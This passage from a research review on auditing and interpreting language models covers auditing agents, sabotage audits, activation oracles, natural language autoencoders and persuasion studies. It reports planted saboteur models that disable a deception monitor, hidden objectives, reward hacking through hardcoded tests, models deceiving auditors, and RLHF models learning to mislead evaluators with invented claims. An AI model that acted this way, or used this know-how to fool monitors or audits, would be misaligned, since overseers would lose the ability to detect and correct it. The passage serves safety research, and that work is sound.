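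Steps 4 and 5 use only elementary psychology, and a program might manage without it. PRISM-4 supposedly comes from a company called Nexus Research, so mentions of users from Anthropic would stand out when its output is compared with ordinary Llama's. A program could send the same request with and without the word "Anthropic" and measure the difference in the replies. The decisive clue came from the subject model, which reproduced conversations or documents about such users that it had learned from.

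Audits for sabotage rely more heavily on psychology. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide it from an audit. Anthropic's internal version of Petri then audited these three models and two benign ones. In one scenario, an engineer asks the model to repair a service that checks AI outputs for signs of deception. A saboteur instead emptied the lists of patterns that the service looks for. In another scenario, an employee demands an unauthorised deployment, invokes the chief executive and gives the model five minutes to comply.

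To write the repair scenario, an auditor has to guess that a saboteur would want to get rid of its monitor, and offer it an innocent-looking opportunity to do so. The deployment scenario draws on knowledge of how people use rank and deadlines to pressure each other. The details must also be believable. Anthropic found that giving an auditing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised its scenarios' win rate for realism from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent.

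A human researcher with two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly, while the agent's report flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Evidence against the other two was visible in individual transcripts but not in the averages over some 2,100 transcripts per audit, because the benign models also misbehaved in various ways. The researcher found much of this evidence by reading the transcripts that scored highest for "bizarre" behaviour. A language model assigns that score, but it measures only how odd the behaviour is, and the researcher could work out the motive afterwards.

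### From purpose-built models to others

All these success rates come from models that were trained or instructed to misbehave. VentureBeat reports that the evaluation and red-teaming agents were tested on the instructed models. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrowly training a model for one behaviour may leave traces that make their models easier to audit than one whose faults developed gradually.

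The training can also distort a comparison of tools in the other direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow secret decision rules. The models followed their rules, but their general chat quality had fallen to 86 per cent of the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method, and the logit lens became better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. In another set of 19 models, the logit lens again did better on models that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Neither result proves that damaged abilities caused the failures, but a tool that fails on a damaged model may be worth retesting on one that has kept its general abilities.

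AuditBench's poor results for the logit lens may have another cause. Three of its models kept an average of 95 per cent of the original performance on instruction-following tests, but their output also drifted off topic and included made-up facts about the models themselves.

Anthropic has used its agents on models with no planted behaviour. Using 111 starting instructions, Petri drew out deception and attempts to undermine oversight from 14 frontier models. The agents can therefore find real faults, but nobody can calculate their success rate without knowing how many faults there were. A model can also deceive the agent auditing it, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

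### Finding a behaviour without understanding it

The argument that auditors need a model of people is that the behaviors they look for, such as concealment, loyalty and flattery, depend on what somebody wants or knows. Concealing something means keeping it from someone who might want to know it, and being loyal means putting one party's interests first. An interpreter that cannot represent people therefore cannot state the hypothesis that a model is doing any of these things. It would also have no reason to check for loyalty to a country before a fondness for even numbers. Knowledge of people narrows the search, which helps because Sheshadri and colleagues found that producing the right hypothesis is harder than checking one.

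An interpreter might still detect a behaviour that it cannot define. The table sorts AuditBench's 14 behaviours by the kind of signal that could reveal them. This sorting is a rough judgement, not a published result.

| Possible signal | Behaviours | What a person would still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual pattern in the text | Rising pep, flattery, self-promotion, encoded messages in training data | The meaning of the pattern |
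| Failure on an objective check | Invented citations, hardcoded tests, exploitable reward functions, agreement with users' errors | The check |
| A difference between matched prompts | Favouring Anthropic researchers, favouring Russia, opposing AI laws, protecting animals, defending objects | The detail to change |
| A purpose behind ordinary replies | Making users emotionally attached | Most of the diagnosis |

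AuditBench provides an example of the first kind. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours that they had not planted. In 2,240 of them, about a fifth, the subject model continued past the end of its answer and made up the user's reply. All but five of these cases came from models with the stronger training against confession, and a bug in that training data caused the problem. A program that searched for user replies inside the model's output could also have found this defect, without any information about people.

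Comparing matched prompts can reveal even a social prejudice. Wang and colleagues trained models to show biases in medical questions, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. They measure r, the share of cases in which a model gives the biased answer, and r_c, the same share for cases that are identical except that the patient's race is left out. A large r with a small r_c indicates a bias. These shares can be calculated without understanding what race is, but someone must first think to test the effect of race. A program could instead try 10,000 details in turn, but with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, it would flag about 100 harmless ones along with any real bias.

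An auditor who compares a model with an earlier version does not have to choose a detail to examine. Wang and colleagues average the activations of a model organism over the first five tokens of 10,000 web passages, subtract the same average for the original model, and translate the difference into candidate words. The subtraction does not require anyone to specify concepts, but a language model then judges whether the words relate to the planted behaviour. The method requires a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared, and training narrow enough that little else has changed.

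Learning speed offers another statistical signal. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model briefly on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, while letting only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up with fewer parameters. They calculate

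R = e(M_p) / e(M_1)

where e scores how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training, M_p is the model trained with the fraction p, and M_1 is the model trained with all the parameters. If the scores were 4 and 8, R would be 0.5.

In a test on five model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour), ten prompting attacks produced that behaviour no more often than they did in control models without it. Training 5 per cent of the parameters distinguished all five organisms from their controls. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from. The examples it used were related to the hidden behaviour but did not match it, so an auditor needs to guess only the general area of the behaviour. For the model that opposes AI legislation, for instance, the examples dismissed safety checks inside AI companies.

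Kane and colleagues then tested for a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6, an open model, falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it rage at users or recommend hard drugs. At p = 5 per cent, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Rage and drug advice may also be harder to teach because developers train against them, so the difference in R may exaggerate what the method can detect. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

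A system needs knowledge of humans to write the examples of emotional distress or sycophancy that the method requires, and to score the results. Language models did the scoring in these experiments. The training and the calculation of R don't require this knowledge.

In some cases the subject model can supply the missing concepts itself. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether the answer was right. They gave the trained model objectives, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the cost, and told it to keep them secret. When they asked it a fixed multiple-choice question about hidden objectives, its answers identified the cases with a secret objective almost perfectly (F1 of 0.98, against 0 for the untrained model). The auditor did not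 have to guess a motive, and a program can read a multiple-choice answer. However, the objectives were in the model's instructions, and a model that acquired its objective in training may not be able to report it.

Emotional attachment is probably the hardest of AuditBench's behaviours to diagnose from statistics. A program could detect that the model asks about users' feelings more often than ordinary Llama does, but a model that was merely kind might ask just as often. An auditor has to know how people become attached to conclude that the questions are meant to make someone dependent. A developer needs that conclusion to decide whether to retrain the model.

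## Models trained to put another model's activations into words

A labelling model or an auditing agent works mostly from text about the subject model, such as excerpts, token lists or transcripts. Researchers can also run the subject model on a prompt, copy some of its activations directly into a second language model, and train that model to answer questions about them in ordinary language. The second model is usually a copy of the subject model, so it shares more of its knowledge of humans with the network it explains than any other kind of interpreter does.

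### From LatentQA to activation oracles

A language model first converts every token into a vector, so it can also process a vector that came from somewhere else. In 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE used this without any training, by inserting an activation into a prompt and having an ordinary model continue the text. But an ordinary model has not been trained on such vectors in place of words, and its answers are often poor.

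LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced later that year, trains the interpreter for the task. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a commercial language model writes training prompts that give an assistant some trait, along with questions and answers about those prompts. The subject model processes a conversation with this assistant, and the interpreter learns to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" from the resulting activations alone. Human concepts therefore enter through both the training questions and the interpreter's own knowledge.

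Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the method to arbitrary questions. A prompt to their interpreter might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first three question marks are placeholders. After the interpreter's second layer, a program adds the subject's vector vᵢ to the interpreter's own vector hᵢ at each placeholder:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

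If hᵢ has length 10 and vᵢ has length 300, the program adds a vector of length 10 in the direction of vᵢ. Vectors from different layers can then enter the interpreter at a suitable strength.

The oracles learn from about a million examples of three kinds. The first is the LatentQA conversations, and the second is yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets. In the third, the oracle is given the activations from up to 20 tokens of ordinary text and has to write the tokens that came before or after them. This third kind needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like.

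Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets that do not appear in the prompt. In one test, twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B gave users hints about a secret word such as "moon" but never output it. The oracle, which had been trained only on activations from ordinary Gemma, named the right word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability tool. On models that follow encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle was right 59 per cent of the time and the best earlier tool 52 per cent. The oracles matched or beat the best interpretability tools on all four auditing tasks, but they are often wrong and are not trained to express uncertainty.

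The original LatentQA may be hard to build on. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it from the released code and trained model.

### A bottleneck of sixteen concepts

An oracle's answer gives no indication of which part of the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by passing each activation a through a narrow list of concepts:

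a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b)

W_enc and b score 32,768 concepts, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb turns these scores back into a vector, a′. The decoder, a copy of the subject model with a small set of extra trainable weights, receives a′ and a question. The encoder does not receive the question, so it cannot select concepts to suit a particular answer.

The encoder and decoder first train together on web text. The subject model reads 32 tokens, the encoder processes its activations on the last 16, and the decoder uses the encoder's output to predict the next 16. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the subject model assumes about its user, such as marital status. On gender and age, which they had excluded from this training, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA model with access to the whole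 activation. A decoder that used a ready-made sparse autoencoder did poorly.

In one example, the subject model's response refused a harmful request and cited the user's safety. The decoder's output cited legal liability, and concepts with labels about liability were active. In another example, the prompt implied that the user was male, and two relevant concepts had labels about the names Jeff and Luis. A reader has to know that these are usually men's names to see the connection. The labels came from the same kind of language-model pipeline as ordinary feature labels.

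### Explanations that a second network can turn back into activations

LatentQA and the question-answering stages of its successors need training questions whose answers are already known. The natural language autoencoder does not, and it is the most important successor of 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe two networks that both start as copies of the subject model. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h and writes a text z of a few paragraphs. The *reconstructor*, which has only the subject's lower layers, reads z and tries to reproduce h. Training minimises the average error

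L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when its text leads to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variation that the reconstructions explain,

1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. It is 0 if the reconstructor always produces the average and 1 if it is perfect.

Without preliminary training, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and list what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each one, then trained both networks on these summaries. The networks scored 0.3 to 0.4 after this step and 0.6 to 0.8 after the reconstruction training.

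The method can give researchers ideas they had not thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

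In this method, another network reads the verbaliser's text, and the verbaliser's reward does not depend on whether a person finds that text convincing. Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument is therefore weaker here, even though the verbaliser contains a full model of humans. The slow selection they concede still applies, because people choose which versions of the method to keep.

### Does a model explain itself better than others do?

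A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the subject model has the same initial weights, so it represents regret by nearly the same direction and doesn't have to work out the concept from excerpts and numbers, as GPT-4 did. It also starts with the subject model's psychological knowledge. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Claude's written reasoning did not mention a test, but the verbaliser wrote that "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that suspicion was really in the activation, the verbaliser did not have to infer it from Claude's behaviour.

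Li, Guo and colleagues trained explainers to label features of Llama 3.1 8B and also tested them on complete activations, which the explainers had not seen in training. The table gives the explanations' simulation scores, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | Complete activations | Differences between two activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject model itself) | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (the previous version) | 49.3 | 32.4 |
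| Llama 3.1 70B, vectors aligned beforehand | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not aligned | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 38.9 | 18.5 |

As with feature labels, the largest model's extra knowledge did not help. On complete activations, it did worse than copying the label of the nearest feature. Aligning its vectors with the subject's, which translates between the two models' internal spaces, nearly tripled its score, so its main problem was the lack of a common format.

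Sharing that format also reduces the training data needed. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score for labelling new features, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its own final score, which was lower than Llama's.

In two other experiments, Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama to predict how an intervention would affect Qwen's output. When the intervention replaced an internal vector, Qwen's predictions were exactly right 64 per cent of the time and Llama's 54 per cent. When it removed a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question, Qwen was right 83 per cent of the time and Llama 58 per cent. Without training, Qwen was right only 5 and 9 per cent of the time, so a model's access to its own workings is of little use until it is trained to report on them.

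Researchers disagree about what the advantage means. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes it to architecture, since a model always computes in its own vector space, while any other model first needs the activations translated. The table supports this view, because a different model, the previous version of Llama, explains Llama 3.1 as well as Llama 3.1 explains itself.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how a model would respond to changed prompts, using data about themselves or about the other model. After training on the other's behaviour, each model predicted it as well as the other did, so neither had an advantage in predicting itself. Qwen did have a large advantage in the experiment with hints. No vectors pass between models in either experiment, so their absence might explain the result here but can't do so on its own.

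### Answers that come from the interpreter

Suppose the subject model has read a sentence about Japan, and someone asks the interpreter which currency the activations refer to. If it answers "the yen", the subject may have been representing the yen, or the interpreter may have recovered only "Japan" and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore evaluates whether a claim is true separately from whether it is grounded in the activation.

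*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used questions of this kind from earlier evaluations. It compared LatentQA and Patchscopes with the same language model given the subject model's input text instead of its activations.

| Subject and interpreter | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
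| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The input text alone was enough to match or beat both methods, and the activations also contain much of that text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the input from the activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. This approach answered 82 per cent of the currency questions and 76 per cent of the questions about athletes' sports correctly, while LatentQA scored 79 and 84 per cent. An interpreter could therefore succeed by reconstructing the prompt and answering it. In further experiments where the two models contained different knowledge, the interpreter's answers often reflected its own knowledge instead of the subject's.

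Interpreters may not always work this way, but a correct answer about Japan is poor evidence that an interpreter used the activations. A good test needs facts that the interpreter could get only from them.

PersonaQA tests interpreters on facts that only the subject model has learned. Researchers invent people, give each one a favourite food, sport and so on, and train the subject model on these facts. The prompt then contains only the person's name, so the interpreter cannot get the answer from the text or from general knowledge. LatentQA models had not done significantly better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles for open-weight models answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 5 per cent for untrained ones, and their Claude oracle reached 35 per cent. The subject models answered over 80 per cent of open-ended questions correctly. The oracles therefore recover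 some information that exists only in the subject model, but they miss most of it. Some of it may not be in the activations they were given, since simple classifiers reached only 25 per cent on a related dataset.

As another control, Karvonen and colleagues ran a model on the same prompt before and after it had learned to give, for example, risky financial advice, and gave the oracle only the difference in activations. The subtraction should cancel out most information about the prompt. The oracle's answers helped an auditing agent identify the subject of the training, but no more than an existing method did.

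Researchers can edit a natural language autoencoder's explanation and see whether the subject model's behaviour changes. Opus 4.6 seemed to plan the word "rabbit" as the rhyme for the next line of a poem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation and changed related words too. They then turned both versions into vectors with the reconstructor and added the difference to Opus's activation. Opus ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the explanation describes something that influences Opus, but only for the part of the text they edited.

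Checking individual claims gave less reassuring results, because the explanations made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, and the rate did not fall during training. For a passage about Korean history, one explanation named a royal chronicle that the passage did not mention. The verbaliser may have identified the theme and added a likely title, or the subject model may have represented the title itself. Because both networks contain the same knowledge, readers cannot tell from the explanation which one supplied the title. Claims were more reliable when they concerned themes rather than details, and when they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

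Shared knowledge also complicates the method's best auditing result. A model had learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, and the verbaliser sometimes named that study. The verbaliser's own training did not include the documents, but it started as a copy of the model that had learned from them, so it may have retained knowledge of the study from that model. The clue is useful to an auditor either way, but it is weak evidence that the particular activation contained information about the study.

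An explanation can produce a good reconstruction and still be wrong. Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while describing it wrongly, as a nickname can identify a person without being accurate. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that his system's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that simple linear classifiers were nevertheless better at classifying the same activations.

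Newer work tries to improve both the tests and the interpreters. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better training conversations, text written by the subject model, and activations from several layers at once, but predicts that these changes will only partly reduce invented and vague answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool and checks whether the explanations reveal that Qwen is making up results. The scores vary too much with the random seed to rank versions of the method. Training on a secretive subject may also cause problems, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

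### The part of a network that is ready for words

An interpreter that answers in words may also miss whatever the subject model does not represent in a form close to words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to find the representations that are in such a form. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

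The derivative measures how a small change in the internal vector at token t would change the final vector at the same or a later token t′. J_ℓ is the average of this derivative over tokens and a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the usual output step, as in the logit lens, gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

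Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such word directions the J-space. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it got worse at complex reasoning. Anthropic adds that the model doesn't need the J-space to recall simple facts or use correct grammar. Most of the model's features lie outside it. The word lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The basic method also finds only concepts that fit in a single token.

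Training could teach an interpreter to describe directions outside the J-space. But it probably describes the J-space best, because it starts from the subject's own ability to put its states into words. It would then do well on deliberate reasoning, including plans to deceive, and less well on the automatic processing that makes up most of what a language model does. Some of that processing is bookkeeping, such as tracking parts of speech or the number of characters in a line, which an interpreter without knowledge of people could perhaps describe just as well. But some of it may be harmful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to say what the trigger is, even when other interpretability methods can detect it.

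### What a decoder without human text could do

No published experiment seems to have trained one of these interpreters from random weights, without pretraining on human text. The closest evidence comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs, which left out the training on Claude's summaries. In some of them, the verbaliser's output became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving, so the objective does not require readable language. But both networks began as copies of a pretrained language model, so these runs do not show how well a decoder without human knowledge would do.

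Pretraining is also hard to separate from the rest of the method. The oracles and concept decoders learn by predicting web text, and the oracles also learn from written questions and answers. A decoder that wasn't pretrained might not learn to write from these examples, but if it did, it would also learn about people from them.

Some of the questions can be answered without sentences. A classifier with no pretraining can identify whether an activation belongs to a category after being trained on labelled examples. A network that outputs only "changed" or "unchanged" could learn to predict the effect of an intervention from measured results. Neither could have produced the hypothesis that a model took its user for a Russian speaker unless someone had already thought of it.

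A verbaliser without human language could still send the reconstructor a code that the two networks had learned together. The code might preserve the activation very well, but, as with the output of a sparse autoencoder, someone would have to work out what each symbol meant.

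## Interpreters designed to model the person they explain to

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose that a language model explain itself in conversation, building a model of what the user knows and misunderstands and adapting its explanations accordingly. This is nearly the opposite of the verbaliser in a natural language autoencoder, which is rewarded when a second network can use its text, whether or not any person finds that text helpful. Most of the interpreters described so far model their readers only as a by-product of training on human text, whereas agentic interpretability makes modelling the reader a design goal.

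### A model that teaches its user

In an agentic method, as Kim and colleagues define it, the model and the user talk over many turns, and the model takes some of the initiative, for instance by clarifying a point the user didn't ask about. Each also builds a mental model of the other. The language model's mental model of the user may be implicit, as when it remembers that the user has never heard of gravitational waves, or explicit, such as a stored graph of what the user has understood so far. Kim and colleagues contrast this with *inspective* interpretability, which examines the network's internal parts.

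They argue that a model with no information about its user must guess what to explain, so it succeeds only by luck or by writing at great length. They also value the user's understanding for its own sake. People who keep learning how these systems work are less likely to fall behind as the systems improve.

One hypothetical example is a chess tutor that builds on earlier work teaching grandmasters new concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman chess program. A tutor based on a language model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play. It would name an unfamiliar concept, for example "super_chess_37", and set puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, since the psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that people learn most from tasks they can manage only with guidance. An interpreter needs a concept of a sacrifice to label a chess feature,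 but the tutor also needs a model of what this particular player thinks a sacrifice is.

In another example, called "open-model surgery", researchers disable connections or amplify activations in a model while it explains what has changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during an operation.

### Problems that the proposal admits

The approach needs a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives successfully, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes uses such as audits for hidden goals. They still think surgery might expose a deceptive model, because the model would have to keep its story consistent with what the interventions reveal. But a deceptive model that understood the researchers well would have some idea of which inconsistencies they were likely to notice. The protection comes mainly from the interventions,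 which researchers can perform without the conversation.

Even an honest model may be unable to explain its own behavior accurately. For example, a model that handles long documents badly may be unable to report that it does. Similarly, Li, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen could rarely predict the effect of an intervention on itself until they trained it to.

Evaluation is difficult because the user's replies help determine the explanation, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two users will have different conversations, so researchers cannot easily repeat an experiment or change one thing at a time. Language models could stand in for users during development, but the aim is to teach people, so tests on people are still needed, and these are slow and expensive.

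Kim and colleagues suggest testing an explanation by how well the user can predict the model's behavior afterward, regardless of whether they liked the explanation. Let f(x, y) be some property of an input x and an output y, such as whether the model would rate y as a good answer to x. After the conversation, the user predicts f for new cases, and the researchers compare these predictions with the true values. For example, someone who has learned that the model gives flowery answers higher ratings should be able to predict which new answers it will rate highly. If nobody can compute f, researchers have to measure a later effect, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

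### The independent-audit argument, premise by premise

Six years earlier, Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that an audit is less independent when the system has knowledge of its auditors. An interpreter designed to model its reader is about the most direct example possible.

Suppose an interpreter offers 100 explanations of why a language model refuses certain requests, and 30 of them are true. A researcher reads them all and accepts the ones she finds convincing.

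The argument starts from the premise that people can misjudge whether an explanation is true. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate it, such as approval given with limited time and information. The researcher is a fairly good judge, but she accepts 20 per cent of the false explanations and rejects 20 per cent of the true ones.

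The argument also rests on the assumption that the researcher's judgement is the only test, as the engineers' judgement was for the transit system. An interpreter that models both the network and the researcher could in principle support either kind of knowledge, but the audit measures only her approval.

A further premise is that a convincing falsehood is easier to produce than a true explanation. Otherwise, the interpreter could win approval most easily by being right. The premise seems plausible for neural networks. For example, Claude's account of head 9.9, which mentions reciprocity and evolution, reads well but is probably mostly wrong.

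The remaining premise is that knowledge of the reader raises the acceptance of false explanations proportionally more than the acceptance of true ones. If a share p of the explanations is true, and the reader accepts a share a of the true ones and b of the false ones, then

P(true | convincing) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

| Interpreter | True explanations accepted | False explanations accepted | Share of accepted explanations that are true |
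|---|---|---|---|
| Has not learned what convinces the researcher | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 63% |
| Has learned what convinces her | 27 of 30 | 42 of 70 | 39% |

The interpreter still produces only 30 true explanations, but a developer who tracked only approval would think it had improved, because the researcher now accepts 69 explanations instead of 38. The interpreter would have to produce about 53 true explanations to bring the last column back to 63 per cent at the new acceptance rates.

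Kim and colleagues could reasonably dispute the last premise, because a good teacher helps people recognise what is true. That would make little difference in this example. If the researcher accepted every true explanation and still only 20 per cent of the false ones, the share of accepted explanations that are true would rise only from 63 to 68 per cent. A reader model helps more when the subject is unfamiliar. For someone who accepts 30 per cent of true explanations and 20 per cent of false ones, the share is 39 per cent, and it would rise to 66 per cent if better teaching led them to accept 90 per cent of the true ones. The chess tutor is for people in roughly this position. Unfortunately, they are also the least able to notice when the tutor is wrong, so they may well accept more false explanations along with more true ones.

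Kumar and Garrabrant also address the hope that the interpreter would learn that people dislike being fooled. They answer that the audit would then depend on the system having captured and satisfied this preference correctly, which is part of what an auditor would want to check.

### Convincing without being correct

The best-known experiment on this question is Wen, Zhong and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which studied training with a reward model, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its models are small by current standards. One, with 7 billion parameters, answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

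| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Imitation of human judgements on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Imitation of general user preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests for each problem | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained model invented more believable statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, and the evaluators made more mistakes judging them even though they spent slightly longer on each.

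These results support the last premise of the audit argument, although the increases of 18 to 24 points are smaller than the 40-point increase in the invented example. If b rose from 20 to 44 per cent and a stayed at 80, the share of accepted explanations that are true would fall from 63 to about 44 per cent. Nobody gave Wen and colleagues' models a description of the evaluators, so an interpreter can become misleading in this way without an explicit description of its reader.

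Wen and colleagues also trained a classifier on the model's activations to detect errors that RLHF had made more convincing. It did little better than guessing, although the same method had detected deliberately planted programming flaws almost perfectly.

Larger experiments have since separated the effect of knowing what persuades people in general from the effect of knowing about a particular person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about British politics with almost 77,000 people. In one experiment, a reward model predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would shift the participant's opinion, and the system sent the reply with the largest predicted shift. With open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by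 2.22 points. Using information about the individual participant increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average.

This is mildly reassuring about agentic interpretability, since knowing what confuses a user may not make an interpreter much better at misleading them. The greater risk seems to come from training on what convinces people in general, which developers already do with most chat models. However, a participant's age and party affiliation are very different from a detailed record of what an auditor has failed to understand.

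Persuasiveness depended much more on how many checkable claims a model made than on whether those claims were false. The methods that produced more claims tended to produce less accurate ones, but falsehood itself did not seem to persuade people. Telling a Llama model to fabricate information lowered its accuracy without making it more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found the same pattern with newer models. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of people, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than these debaters did, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to human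 speed and message length, the systems made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

The participants could hardly tell when a persuader was misleading them. Their sense that it had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

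These conversations were about politics and charity, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade. An auditor reading about a neural network has more expertise and better tools than the participants did, and the AI systems' advantage was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. But an explanation several paragraphs long also contains many claims, and their number alone may make it more convincing to a reader. Most of the persuasive effect had faded by the time the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, but that would not help an auditor who approves a model the same day.

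### Checking explanations instead of approving them

Unlike a political argument, an explanation of a network usually implies something measurable, so human judgement need not be the only test. Researchers can check whether the explanation predicts activations or the effect of an intervention, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues did with GPT-4's labels. *Thoughts on Human Models* allows for this, suggesting that some methods based on human feedback might work without human models if the feedback came instead from a purely algorithmic, independent source.

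In the invented example, suppose 95 per cent of true explanations and 10 per cent of false ones pass such a check. If the researcher applies it to the 69 explanations she accepted from the interpreter that models what convinces her, about 86 per cent of those that pass will be true. But if the interpreter has also learned what the check looks like, and 60 per cent of its false explanations pass, only about 50 per cent of those that pass will be true.

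When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgement, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. But in the main experiment, the reward for programming came from an automatic check that used only two easy tests per problem, which Wen and colleagues had chosen to resemble what their evaluators would write. After this training, incorrect programs passed all of the three to five tests that the evaluators wrote. One of these programs passed only 27 per cent of the full set of tests, while an easily rejected program from before the training had passed 58 per cent.

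So a check has to cover the behaviour that matters and include cases that the interpreter could not prepare for. Testing a model on a thousand ordinary prompts will reveal little if it misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. The explanation also has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be wrong. "Active on 'wish' before 'had'" can be tested on every sentence, but "the model wants to please its user" predicts very little until someone decides what would please the user in a particular conversation, which makes the check depend on human judgement again.

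### Explanations for a language-model reader

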